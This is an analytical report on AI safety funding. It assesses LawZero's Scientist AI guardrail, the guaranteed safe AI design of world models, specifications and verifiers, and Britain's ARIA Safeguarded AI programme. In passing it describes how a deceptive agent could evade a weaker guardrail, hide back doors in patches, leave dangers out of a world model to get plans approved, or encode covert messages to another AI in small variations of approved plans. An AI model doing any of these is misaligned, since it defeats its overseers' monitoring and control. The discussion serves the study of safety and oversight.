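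But mistakes are often not independent. If the Predictor is wrong about how a certain type of transformer fails, it may approve all 20 steps for the same reason. When the error comes from gaps in the data, the theorem doesn't cover it, because it measures safety against the best reading of the available evidence rather than the truth. When the error comes from imperfect training, R or C may be larger than the paper argues. The paper gives plausible reasons to expect small values but doesn't measure them in a real network.

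The Predictor might also develop a goal that nobody rewarded it for having. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to appear in the Explainer's written arguments or else distort many safety-related answers, and that training penalises such distortion. They concede that the network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words. Their argument is a reasonable answer to the fear that any capable system will automatically develop goals, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the Predictor will develop one.

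The theorem has other limits that matter to a funder. It does not cover deliberate misuse, inputs designed to trick the Predictor, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or groups of Predictors that interact.

In July, most of the practical work still had to be done. The paper lists what the software for rewriting the training data must do, but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues also say that researchers still need to test whether the distinction between facts and claims works in informal subjects, where the data contain few direct observations, and they leave empirical validation for later. When NVIDIA donated computing resources that month, LawZero (2026) described them as essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. The September funding announcement contains no test results.

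### Would it work, and would anyone use it?

LawZero could use research money to answer much of the first question, whether the system is possible. It could train two small models, one on the original text and one on the rewritten version, and compare how well they separate true claims from popular false ones. That would probably cost a small part of C$300 million. If the rewritten data gave no advantage, the governments would have a strong reason to pause. A good result would be less conclusive, because the dangerous behaviour that the design should prevent may appear only in much more capable models, so the governments would have to wait longer to learn whether the method makes a powerful AI safe.

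The steps towards a guardrail are clearer than the steps towards a whole new AI. LawZero's immediate goal, Patriquin reported, is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, said the technology had several possible uses and that LawZero might end up with a completely new alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. To build that alternative, LawZero would have to reliably rewrite an enormous amount of data and then match the abilities of conventionally trained models. Nobody has published steps for this that a funder could check one by one.

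The guardrail may also fail if an agent tries to deceive it. An agent hiding a back door in a patch will try to make the patch look harmless, and a guardrail that is worse at software than the agent may miss the back door. The safety theorem is mainly about whether the Predictor itself has bad intentions. It excludes attempts to trick the Predictor, which a guardrail for misaligned agents would have to withstand. The designers would have the system abstain when it is uncertain, but a weak guardrail would then have to block a strong agent very often.

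A guardrail as capable as the agent would also be expensive. Suppose each agent action and each run of the Predictor cost 10 cents in computing. Checking every action once would double the bill. If each check used ten arguments from the Explainer, at another 10 cents each, it would cost about a dollar, and the bill would be 11 times the original. An operator could instead run a one-cent check on every action and a full check on the riskiest 2%, which would raise the average cost per action from 10 cents to about 13. That seems affordable, but the cheap check has to identify the risky actions, and a deceptive agent will try to get past it.

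Customers will also care about false alarms. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 200 steps per job will finish only 13% of its jobs without an interruption. LawZero could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the guardrail would then miss more real dangers. No one can judge whether companies would accept the tool without seeing both error rates at the same threshold.

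Some evidence suggests there will be demand. Patriquin reported that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, and that Andrew Nathaniel Forde, head of AI research at KPMG Canada, thinks the gap in trust is widening. Precedence Research, a market research firm, forecasts a worldwide market of US$21 billion by 2035, though that figure covers all products that manage AI trust, risk and security. These are mostly reasons for a bank or an insurer to buy protection against ordinary failures. To prevent a catastrophe, the few companies with the most powerful models would have to let an outside tool stop their own systems. Saine mentioned Cohere as a possible partner. A trial there could show whether the guardrail is practical, but not whether the companies with the most powerful models would adopt it.

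Ramadori told Patriquin that LawZero would celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought its product. That attitude is admirable in a non-profit, but the governments would then have spent up to C$300 million with little effect, unless LawZero's research had helped the other companies improve.

LawZero's announcement gives no date for a finished system. CityNews reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, claimed people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they are right, LawZero has about three years to hire most of its staff, set up its computers, train the system and persuade companies to use it. A guardrail might be ready by then, but a new AI that competes with the best commercial models looks much less likely. The case for funding such an AI is stronger if the danger is ten or twenty years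 away.

### Could success make things worse?

It would be easy to turn the Predictor into an agent. A programmer could write a short loop that queries the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and repeats. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent this. They would put a guardrail in the loop, but anyone with a copy of the Predictor could remove the guardrail. The public would therefore need to know who can get a copy and how well LawZero protects it from theft.

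A better Predictor would also help developers build better agents. LawZero wants Scientist AI to speed up scientific discovery, and Bengio and colleagues argue that the same training makes it both accurate and safe. If they are right about the accuracy, other developers could copy the Explainer or the method of rewriting data and use it in agents with ordinary goals and no guardrail. Publishing the research would make this easier, although wide publication is one of the best reasons to fund it publicly.

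The award is less than a tenth of 1% of what American investors put into AI in 2025, so the extra computing and staff will hardly change the overall pace of AI development. But the ideas it funds can spread much more widely. LawZero could publish its safety tests and failures in full, and ask outside reviewers to examine methods that mainly increase capability before it releases them. This review would make its research somewhat less open, and so less useful to others, but that seems worthwhile for a project whose purpose is safety.

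People may also trust the system too early. In LawZero's announcement, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described the goal as an "inherently safe artificial intelligence" that works purely on the basis of facts. The paper's conclusions are much narrower. Most of the data would be claims rather than established facts, the answers would be probabilities, and the safety result depends on assumptions that still need testing. An official who had heard only the minister's description might let an AI agent control a water supply because it came with a Scientist AI guardrail. *AI Safety* more cautiously treats the Predictor as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls around it. Ministers would do better to describe Scientist AI as an experiment until outside testers have published results.

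### The case for one large award

Named critics of the award are hard to find. Cohere's Aidan Gomez dismissed the extinction estimates at the Montreal conference and objected to a few Silicon Valley companies setting safety standards, but CityNews didn't report him criticizing the money for LawZero.

The safety argument for the award is fairly strong up to a point. In Scientist AI, the guardrail depends on the Predictor, which depends on the rewritten data, so a permanent team can build them together more easily than ten universities with separate grants. Testing them at scale takes a lot of computing power, which Ramadori gave as one reason for seeking federal money. The maximum award is about seven times what LawZero started with, so public money will probably make possible work that LawZero's donors would not have funded. LawZero also has less reason than a company to withhold its results.

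None of this is a reason for the governments to promise so much to one team before seeing results. In July, Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND (2026), announced ten finalists for a €125 million challenge to build new AI laboratories in Europe. A jury of researchers and company founders chose them from applicants in more than 30 countries. According to the University of Tübingen, SPRIND challenges run in stages, and only the best teams stay in and receive more money after each one. Germany's contribution to LawZero alone equals 80% of the budget for all ten teams. The challenge aims to build competitive AI companies, so it isn't a direct alternative to safety research, but it shows that Germany already has a way to fund several unproven AI teams at once and drop the weaker ones.

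LawZero also has a much smaller grant from Britain's Alignment Project, which funds many recipients. A large award reduces commercial pressure on LawZero but may increase political pressure. BetaKit reported that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from both markets and governments. If it receives most of the C$300 million, the Canadian and German governments will have given it several times as much as its founding donors did. Its scientists could then find it awkward to criticise either government's AI policy, or to report that the main idea has failed.

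The words "up to" let the governments fix part of this. They could release the money for large-scale training only after the small comparison of rewritten and ordinary data, and pay for a commercial guardrail only after outside testers have tried it against deceptive agents and published how many harmful actions it missed. Neither condition would require LawZero to have a finished system. If the private agreement already contains conditions like these, publishing them would answer the most serious objection to the award.

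### National independence and jobs

The ministers also gave reasons that had little to do with whether Scientist AI would work. In LawZero's announcement, Solomon talked about strengthening Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", meaning its ability to develop AI without depending on other countries. Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, mentioned good jobs, and Wildberger mentioned technological sovereignty. CityNews reported that when someone at the conference asked Solomon whether AI threatens human existence, he didn't answer directly and said that the government takes all the risks seriously.

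These aims were part of government policy well before the award. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025) stressed the need for "commercial champions" and set out plans for a joint declaration to encourage companies to sell and adopt AI. In a March 2026 speech published by the Bundesregierung (2026), the German digital ministry argued that Germany must build AI and not just buy it, and linked AI to growth and jobs. Canada's national AI strategy, released in June, proposed to treat the large models behind tools like ChatGPT as "strategic assets", The Logic reported. It named Cohere and LawZero as Canadian developers.

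LawZero could provide jobs and computing capacity even if its central idea fails. These may be good reasons to spend public money, although they don't make the Predictor any more likely to work. If other researchers could use the computers afterwards, the net cost of trying the idea would be lower than C$300 million. But a minister who counts these benefits should compare LawZero with other ways of getting them, such as a data centre open to all Canadian universities.

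The two sets of aims can also conflict. The safety benefit would be greatest if American and Chinese companies used the guardrail too, but a government that wants a national champion may prefer to keep the best technology at home. The conflict would be sharper if early tests went badly, because safety would then be a reason to stop or change the project, while the office in Berlin and the computing centre in Canada would be reasons to keep paying for it.

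## Guaranteed safe AI: can the design work?

LawZero would use a neural network to estimate the chance that an AI agent's next action will cause harm. A more ambitious proposal, which Bengio also helped write, would let an AI act only if a computer could prove that the chance of harm was below a set limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of designs "guaranteed safe AI". David Dalrymple worked at ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme set out to build one.

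The case for proof starts from the limits of testing. Testers who fail to make an AI misbehave may have missed an input that would. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, and users found ways around its safety rules within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for modelling a system before relying on it, but weaker evidence for proofs, because engineers don't prove that a bridge will stand, and they also depend on inspections and wide safety margins.

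### The three parts, on a power grid

The design has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions. A safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier looks for a proof that the AI's proposed action meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention power grids as a use for the design but don't work through an example, so this one is invented. A city will need between 900 and 1,000 megawatts over the next five minutes. Two transmission lines can bring in cheap wind power, and each can carry 600 megawatts. A gas plant in the city can supply up to 500. Every five minutes, an AI proposes how much power to import and how much to generate.

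The specification requires that the city gets all the power it needs and that neither line carries more than 600 megawatts. The world model contains the range of demand and the equations for how power flows, including how one line takes over the load if the other fails. In the model, the chance that both lines fail in the same five minutes is less than one in a million.

Wind power is cheap, so the AI proposes importing 700 megawatts. Each line would normally carry 350, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all 700. The verifier finds no proof and blocks the plan. The AI then proposes importing 550 megawatts and running the gas plant at 350 to 450, depending on demand. If one line fails under this plan, the other carries 550. The plan meets the specification at every level of demand in the range unless both lines fail, so the verifier can certify that the chance of harm is below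 one in a million.

The AI that wrote the plan could be an enormous neural network that nobody understands, and this answers a common objection. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, points out that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), but replies that the designers want proofs about what the large network proposes to do, not about the network itself.

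The verifier can be simple. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. The AI could therefore supply the proof along with the plan.

### Weaker and stronger guarantees

The strong version of guaranteed safe AI is a proved limit on harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. The table gives examples from the bottom, middle and top of each scale.

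| Part | Weak | In between | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | A neural simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification | Human judges' general impressions | Handwritten rules for a few narrow properties | A complete account of everything people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever | A proved upper limit on the chance of failure |

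Only the top three levels of verifier, 8 to 10, give a strong guarantee. A search that would eventually cover every case may not have reached the important one after a week. At level 8, the operator at least knows how much the search has left to cover. Level 9 gives a proved limit, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read.

A high score on one scale doesn't make up for a low score on another. If the world model is poor, even an excellent verifier will produce proofs that may not hold in the real world. The grid example combines a level 9 proof with narrow handwritten rules and a model that engineers could audit, which is roughly the best anyone could hope for in the near future.

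People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list everything a person might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier must then find a proof that holds in every case. In the grid example, the model allows for a range of demand, so it doesn't need to know who will switch on a kettle. The method is much less useful for a chatbot. A reader might do almost anything after seeing a message, including something terrible, so if the model allowed for every reaction, the verifier couldn't prove that any message was safe.

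### What a proof is worth if the model is wrong

The main weakness of the design is easy to put in numbers. Let ε be the proved limit on the chance of harm if the world model is right, and let δ be the chance that the model is wrong. Then:

real chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If the model is right, the proof limits the chance of harm to ε. Otherwise, the proof gives no protection, so the calculation has to count harm as certain.

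| Proved limit (ε) | Chance the model is wrong (δ) | Limit on the real risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| One in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |
| One in a million | One in a million | 0.0002% |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger, as in the second row, barely changes the limit, but making the model ten times more reliable cuts it to about a tenth.

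In the grid example, the two lines might run through the same forest, so one wildfire could destroy both. Or each line might safely carry only 500 megawatts on a very hot day. If one line then failed, the other would overheat carrying 550 megawatts, and the city could lose power even though the proof contained no mistake.

The sum is an upper limit, and the real risk may be much lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If harm followed in only one in a hundred such cases, a 1% chance of a wrong model would add about 0.01 percentage points to the risk. But the operator would need evidence for the one-in-a-hundred figure from outside the proof.

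Evidence for δ is also hard to get. Suppose engineers compare the grid model with five years of records and find it was right on all 1,826 days. By a standard statistical rule, they could say with 95% confidence that it is wrong on fewer than about one day in 600, which is useful but far from one in a million. Even that result assumes that the days are independent and that the future will resemble the past.

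Risk also accumulates across decisions. The grid AI makes 105,120 decisions a year, so limiting the risk of each one to one in a million still allows a risk of about 10% over the year, even with a perfect model. The operator would need a limit of one in a billion per decision to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.01%.

Dalrymple and colleagues do a similar calculation for errors in the model. If the model has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for 1,000 steps has at least about a 90% chance of staying safe (0.9999^1000). For ten steps, the chance is at least 99.9%. They therefore suggest approving the AI for short periods and verifying it again before each renewal. The grid still goes through the same number of steps in a year, so shorter periods help only if somebody corrects the model between them or a safer system takes over when it fails.

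The AI's search can also raise δ. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, and the model omits a danger in ten of them. Those ten may look unusually cheap because the model leaves out the precautions needed. An AI that picks the cheapest plan to pass the verifier could easily choose one of the ten, so the model may be wrong about the chosen plan far more than 1% of the time. The specification has the same weakness. A measure of harm that works well in ordinary conditions can fail once a capable AI searches for plans that score well on it.

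### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

The published criticism is mostly about δ. Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to prove things about the real world, so a proof can cover only a simplified and uncertain picture of it. Ammann quotes his objections and answers them at length.

Ammann accepts that every model is imperfect but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be right even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and also for some things that can't.

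This is a good reply in principle, but caution costs money. If the grid model assumed that each line could carry only 500 megawatts, to allow for hot days, the AI would have to cut imports from 550 megawatts to 500. If gas costs £60 more per megawatt-hour than wind, this would cost about £26 million a year. A model can also be too cautious to be of any use. If it assumed that a wildfire could take out both lines at any moment, no plan would pass, because the gas plant can't supply the city alone.

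A commenter under Ammann's essay, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. That seems too harsh for power grids, whose operators already plan for the loss of any single line, but fair for human psychology. When another commenter asked how anyone could build a cautious model of the human mind, a reader suggested limiting how many bits the AI could send to people, but admitted that nobody knows a safe number.

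Dickson next objects that even with perfect rules, a prover would need detailed measurements of the present state of the world, which don't exist for something like a human body. Ammann replies that complete measurements matter only if the model has to make exact predictions, and gives the example of machines that make DNA to order. A program could stop someone from making a dangerous virus by comparing each protein the DNA codes for with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and blocking anything that might help a virus get in. Ammann admits that this is beyond current abilities and would also block some useful gene therapies.

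Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in a comment on Ammann's essay that he never proposed such a proof. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Such a machine would be valuable and much easier to build. But the board would have to make all the biological judgments, and the proof wouldn't catch its mistakes.

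Dickson also asks why there are so few proofs about physical systems if they are practical. A drone with a proof that it could never hurt anyone would be worth a great deal, but nobody sells one. The engineers behind NASA's Perseverance Mars lander used formal verification only to show that its software had no internal bugs, and had no proof that it would land safely. Ammann points to existing uses in aviation and railways, to a small operating system kernel called seL4 with a full proof of correctness, and to HACMS, a DARPA programme on software that attackers can't exploit. These precedents show that the method works for software and for controllers in simple surroundings, but not that it works for an AI as general as a frontier model.

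Hardware adds another gap between the proof and the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that their machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help, but someone would still have to build and inspect that hardware.

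### Has the design only moved the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the design moves the problem into the world model without solving it. The designers still have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend the time listing the threats that worry them and working out whether each one is serious.

Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an outside engineer can ask whether the figure of 600 megawatts holds on hot days and get it changed, which nobody can do with an assumption hidden in a neural network. Once a grid operator has a good model and specification, it can also check each new AI against them with little extra work, which makes adoption more likely.

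Dalrymple and colleagues make two stronger claims that are harder to accept. The first is that if nobody can model the world well enough to prove an AI safe, presumably nobody can make sure it is safe by any other method. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But a proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. And even if an AI's network contained an excellent model of the world, people might not be able to read it.

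Their best answer to a faulty model is a monitor that would compare the model's predictions with what actually happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two differ. In a version Ammann describes, the verifier checks only that, for the next two steps, the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover. That is much easier than proving that the AI will be safe for a year. If the monitor caught nine out of ten model errors in time, a δ of 1% would in effect fall to 0.1%.

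The comment apparently by Hatfield-Dodds praises monitoring but adds that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a little unfair, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. But the complaint about the word "guaranteed" is reasonable, and Ammann says the approach doesn't promise 100% safety. Monitors can also miss problems. If a power line is weaker than its rating, for example, the first sign may be that it overheats.

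A clever AI might also hide a message to another AI in its approved plans. Importing 549 megawatts instead of 550 makes no difference to the city, but a long series of such choices could encode the message. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only correct one, for example the single cheapest plan. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which limits it to one bit of information each time.

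For a funder, the most awkward objection is about scope. According to the same comment, advocates talk about well-understood, closed systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of powerful general AI when asked why it matters. Ammann acknowledges that the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes, but not chatbots. Ammann argues that many narrow uses could add up, and that protecting power and water systems would limit the damage a hostile AI could do.

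That is a sensible reason to fund the narrow uses. It is a much weaker reason to fund the larger aim of safely containing very powerful AI, because companies sell AI agents that write to people, browse the web and run other software. A company that restricted its agent to tasks with a good world model would lose most of its customers.

Some of the design's supporters soon accepted that its larger aim could not yet be achieved. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Dalrymple contributed, and three of his co-authors, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, helped plan the resulting document. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) concluded that, with the models and methods of the time, it was "not possible" to use formal and quantitative verification to give strong assurance about how frontier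 systems behave. It added that further work might change this, and suggested that guarantees could cover parts of a system, if not all of it.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of highly specialised labour. AI has since taken over much of that labour, as they hoped it would, which has made this part of the problem much easier.

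The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (2026) describes a mathematician with a five-year grant to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In September 2026, dozens of Anthropic's AI agents completed that task in 11 days. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described how 1,000 agents did it again with general-purpose tools. The second run took 28.7 hours and produced a third as much text, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). The two times aren't directly comparable, because the second team started with 59 intermediate statements to prove and 47 smaller results from earlier work.

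According to the same report, one agent in the second run estimated the chance of finishing the hardest part at under 1%. About 750 agents then split that part into 2,418 smaller tasks and finished it.

The length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle either. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof originally ran to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a 43.1-million-line version for the proof checker Lean in 24 days. During this work, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in one of the published arguments and had to use a different one (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

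Nobody needs to read all 43 million lines, because Lean checks every step. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) notes, but programmers have written its core in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. A funder can now reasonably expect a very small ε for many problems that people can state precisely.

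These results badly weaken the objection that proofs take too much work. They do less to answer Dickson, who had already expected AI to help with proofs and thought the harder work lay in the model and the specification. An engineer can't prove that a grid plan is safe without knowing how much power the lines can carry, whereas proving Fermat's Last Theorem requires no measurements.

Even in mathematics, someone has to check that the computer proved the intended statement. The website Left to Solve lets volunteers' AI agents work on open problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* (2026) reports that some of these agents produced valid proofs of questions that people had translated wrongly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a separate check that the theorem in its proof matched the standard version. This check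 was possible because Lean's mathematical library already contained the correct statement, but no such library exists for the state of a city's power lines.

Physics shows the difference. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics are mathematically sound. Five physicists then had to check that the computer code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026). Physicists already trusted the equations because their predictions match experiments extremely closely. The proof showed that part of the theory is mathematically sound, but only experiments could show that it describes nature.

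Ammann expects AI assistants to draft world models too, and to suggest cases that people have missed, while experts check the result. Checking could become the bottleneck. If an engineer can audit 50 lines an hour, a model of 10,000 lines takes 200 hours, and a model of a million lines takes 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of one person's work. No program can reject bad models the way Lean rejects bad proofs, whoever wrote them. An AI trying to get a dangerous plan approved could leave the danger out of the model and then write a correct proof.

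Dickson also feared that AI would become useful for this work only once it was already too dangerous. If he meant proofs, he was too pessimistic, since companies already have AI that writes them. The question is still open for world models. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to use a narrow AI that knew mathematics and computer science but little about the outside world. Anthropic instead used a general-purpose model for Fermat. Using such a model does no harm when Lean checks the work, but it would be riskier if the same AI wrote the world model.

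AI companies already spend heavily on proof-writing, so government funding for it would probably add little. Measuring how often world models fail and writing specifications for real infrastructure look much more neglected.

### Do impossibility theorems settle it?

Some people dismiss guaranteed safe AI, saying that mathematicians have proved it impossible. They usually cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It states, roughly, that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will behave in a given way.

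The theorem is correct, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs, and regularly do. Designers can also write software in a form that makes proofs easier, or require the AI to propose only plans that it can prove safe. The verifier can block any plan for which it finds no proof, though this will block some safe plans too, as the drug-dosing system did when it gave no answer in one case out of five.

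Computing time is a more practical limit. A network of 100 on/off switches has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible settings, far too many to check one by one. Verifiers have to use shortcuts that rule out huge numbers of settings at once, but these exist for only some systems. A government can fund trials to find out which ones.

### A test that could change minds

The evidence suggests that whether the design can work depends on the version. It already works for software, where the surroundings are mostly other software and δ can be small, and it should work in many more places as proofs become easier to produce. Hatfield-Dodds also likes this use, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other AI safety work. For a power grid, the steps are fairly clear, but nobody knows how reliable the model would be. For a general AI that talks to people and acts on the open internet, nobody has described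 how to get from today's models to one that could support a useful proof.

The power grid is therefore a good place for an experiment. The sceptical commenter on Ammann's essay called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", but said they would love to see a demonstration project. Another reader replied that the idea was less than a year old, which was a fair defence in early 2025 but is weaker now.

A team could build a model of a real grid from five years of records, then count how often the grid's behavior over the next five years fell outside the range the model allowed. A second team could use a powerful AI to search for plans that pass the verifier but cause a blackout in a separate, more detailed simulator. This second test matters more, because the old records cover only the grid's behavior under human operators, who weren't looking for mistakes in the model. If the second team found such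 plans easily and kept finding them after several rounds of repairs, the government would have good reason not to pay for anything more ambitious.

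## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and its cancellations

Britain has already paid for one attempt at guaranteed safe AI through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created in 2022 to fund high-risk, high-payoff research. The explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* mention a plan to invest £800 million in such a body.

Under the Act, ARIA may give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". Ministers can't dissolve the agency for ten years, so a run of failed projects is unlikely to close it. Individual programmes have no such protection. ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a budget of £59 million and cancelled two large parts of the plan within two years.

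### The original plan

David Dalrymple, the first programme director, proposed in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check what another AI was about to do and let it act only within agreed limits on risk. He split the work into three technical areas, each meant to disprove a common objection.

| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
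| Scaffolding | Nobody can define safety mathematically for the real world | Tools that let ordinary engineers write world models and specifications |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably met the definition couldn't compete | A simulated controller that is provably safe and outperforms existing ones |
| Applications | Customers would buy mainstream AI anyway | An organisation using the system in its real operations |

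More ambitiously, Dalrymple hoped that rival powers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees until the most dangerous period was over. In his simplified model, which used assumed rather than measured figures, they would have reason to agree if the wait was shorter than 15 years and the guaranteed systems earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn. He thought the prevailing view was that the wait would be about 30 years and the earnings 3%, and that a successful programme could shift those expectations to 13 years and 6%. Much of the programme's promised benefit therefore depended on persuading governments and companies outside ARIA's control.

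ARIA planned to release the money in stages. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million for the software and interfaces in the first area, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. The first phase of applications had £5.4 million for collecting data and finding out what users needed, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

The largest single award was £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. ARIA first offered £1 million to up to five teams, who would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's call for that phase, said the agency "may choose to fund zero teams".

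The call for the main award, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required applicants to find at least £3.6 million from other sources and the winner to report against technical milestones. ARIA also asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf AI could already do and to predict how much general progress in AI would improve those results over the next two years, which was a sensible way to test whether the funding would achieve anything that would not have happened anyway.

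### What ARIA cancelled

ARIA never made the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he had told two colleagues that he would probably select no one. The agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. Dalrymple said this conversation took place shortly before applications closed. The published deadline was 1 October, which places the halt earlier than the November date people often give because of the interview.

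Early in 2026, ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications, in which two to four teams would have built working products or run pilots in areas such as energy and supply chains by the end of 2027. Teams from the first phase could finish their projects, and ARIA said on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it might grant extensions to a few that had done exceptionally well.

That spring, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, took over as director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as a normal part of the agency's model. Directors usually serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension, and ARIA thinks a deadline makes them quicker to cut projects that aren't working. Dalrymple had served for almost three years, which fits that account.

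In May, Ammann moved the £18 million to the tools and made cybersecurity the first application in *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the programme thesis. Teams would use AI to write important software along with proofs that it is secure. Dalrymple's leading example in November had been a firewall, a program that controls which network traffic gets through. Many power stations and water systems that used to communicate over dedicated wires now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A proof could show that a firewall never lets through a forbidden type of message.

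Ammann also renumbered the technical areas, which makes ARIA's website confusing:

| Work | Number before May 2026 | Number since May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | TA1 (Scaffolding) | TA1 (Tooling) |
| Machine learning | TA2 | None, cancelled |
| Applications | TA3 | TA2 |

"TA2" can mean either the cancelled £18 million award or the current work on secure software. Older documents place the programme in a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI", while newer ones place the same programme in "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

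### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA gave different reasons for different cuts. It stopped the machine-learning award because Dalrymple expected ordinary AI companies to produce many of the same capabilities soon. He said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, showed the same trend. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than when the programme began.

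This prediction has held up well for proofs. Less than a year after the interview, AI agents were writing very long computer-checked proofs. But the £18 million was also meant to pay for AI that helps experts build world models, methods of reasoning consistently with those models, and training controllers with a safe backup. General progress should help with all of these, but it has not yet shown that anyone can build a world model reliable enough to support a strong guarantee, which was the hardest part of the design.

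ARIA dropped the second phase of applications because it concluded that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The applications were meant to show companies a safer way to sell access to powerful AI than an open-ended chatbot. Customers would receive only outputs the gatekeeper had approved, such as a plan for running a power grid. This would reduce the danger only if people couldn't get equally powerful AI without a gatekeeper. If they could, a criminal could use that AI instead, though a hospital could still use the gatekeeper to make its own systems safer.

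Ammann added that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper had become less likely. Without an agreement, a country that restricted its AI to systems with guarantees would give up most of the economic value while its rivals carried on. Ammann therefore turned to making society harder to damage, whatever AI other people use.

Only the expectation of general progress makes the cancelled research less necessary. The spread of powerful AI and the lack of an international agreement mean that a working gatekeeper would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because the people who most need restraining wouldn't have to use it. ARIA didn't report that the design had failed a technical test, so the cancellations are weak evidence about whether guaranteed safe AI is possible. They are stronger evidence that a plan can lose its value while its technical prospects stay the same or improve.

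### What the money has bought

The cancelled work was cheap compared with what ARIA had planned to spend. The preparatory phases for machine learning and applications had a combined budget of £6.4 million, about 11% of the programme's budget. Some of that work may still be useful.

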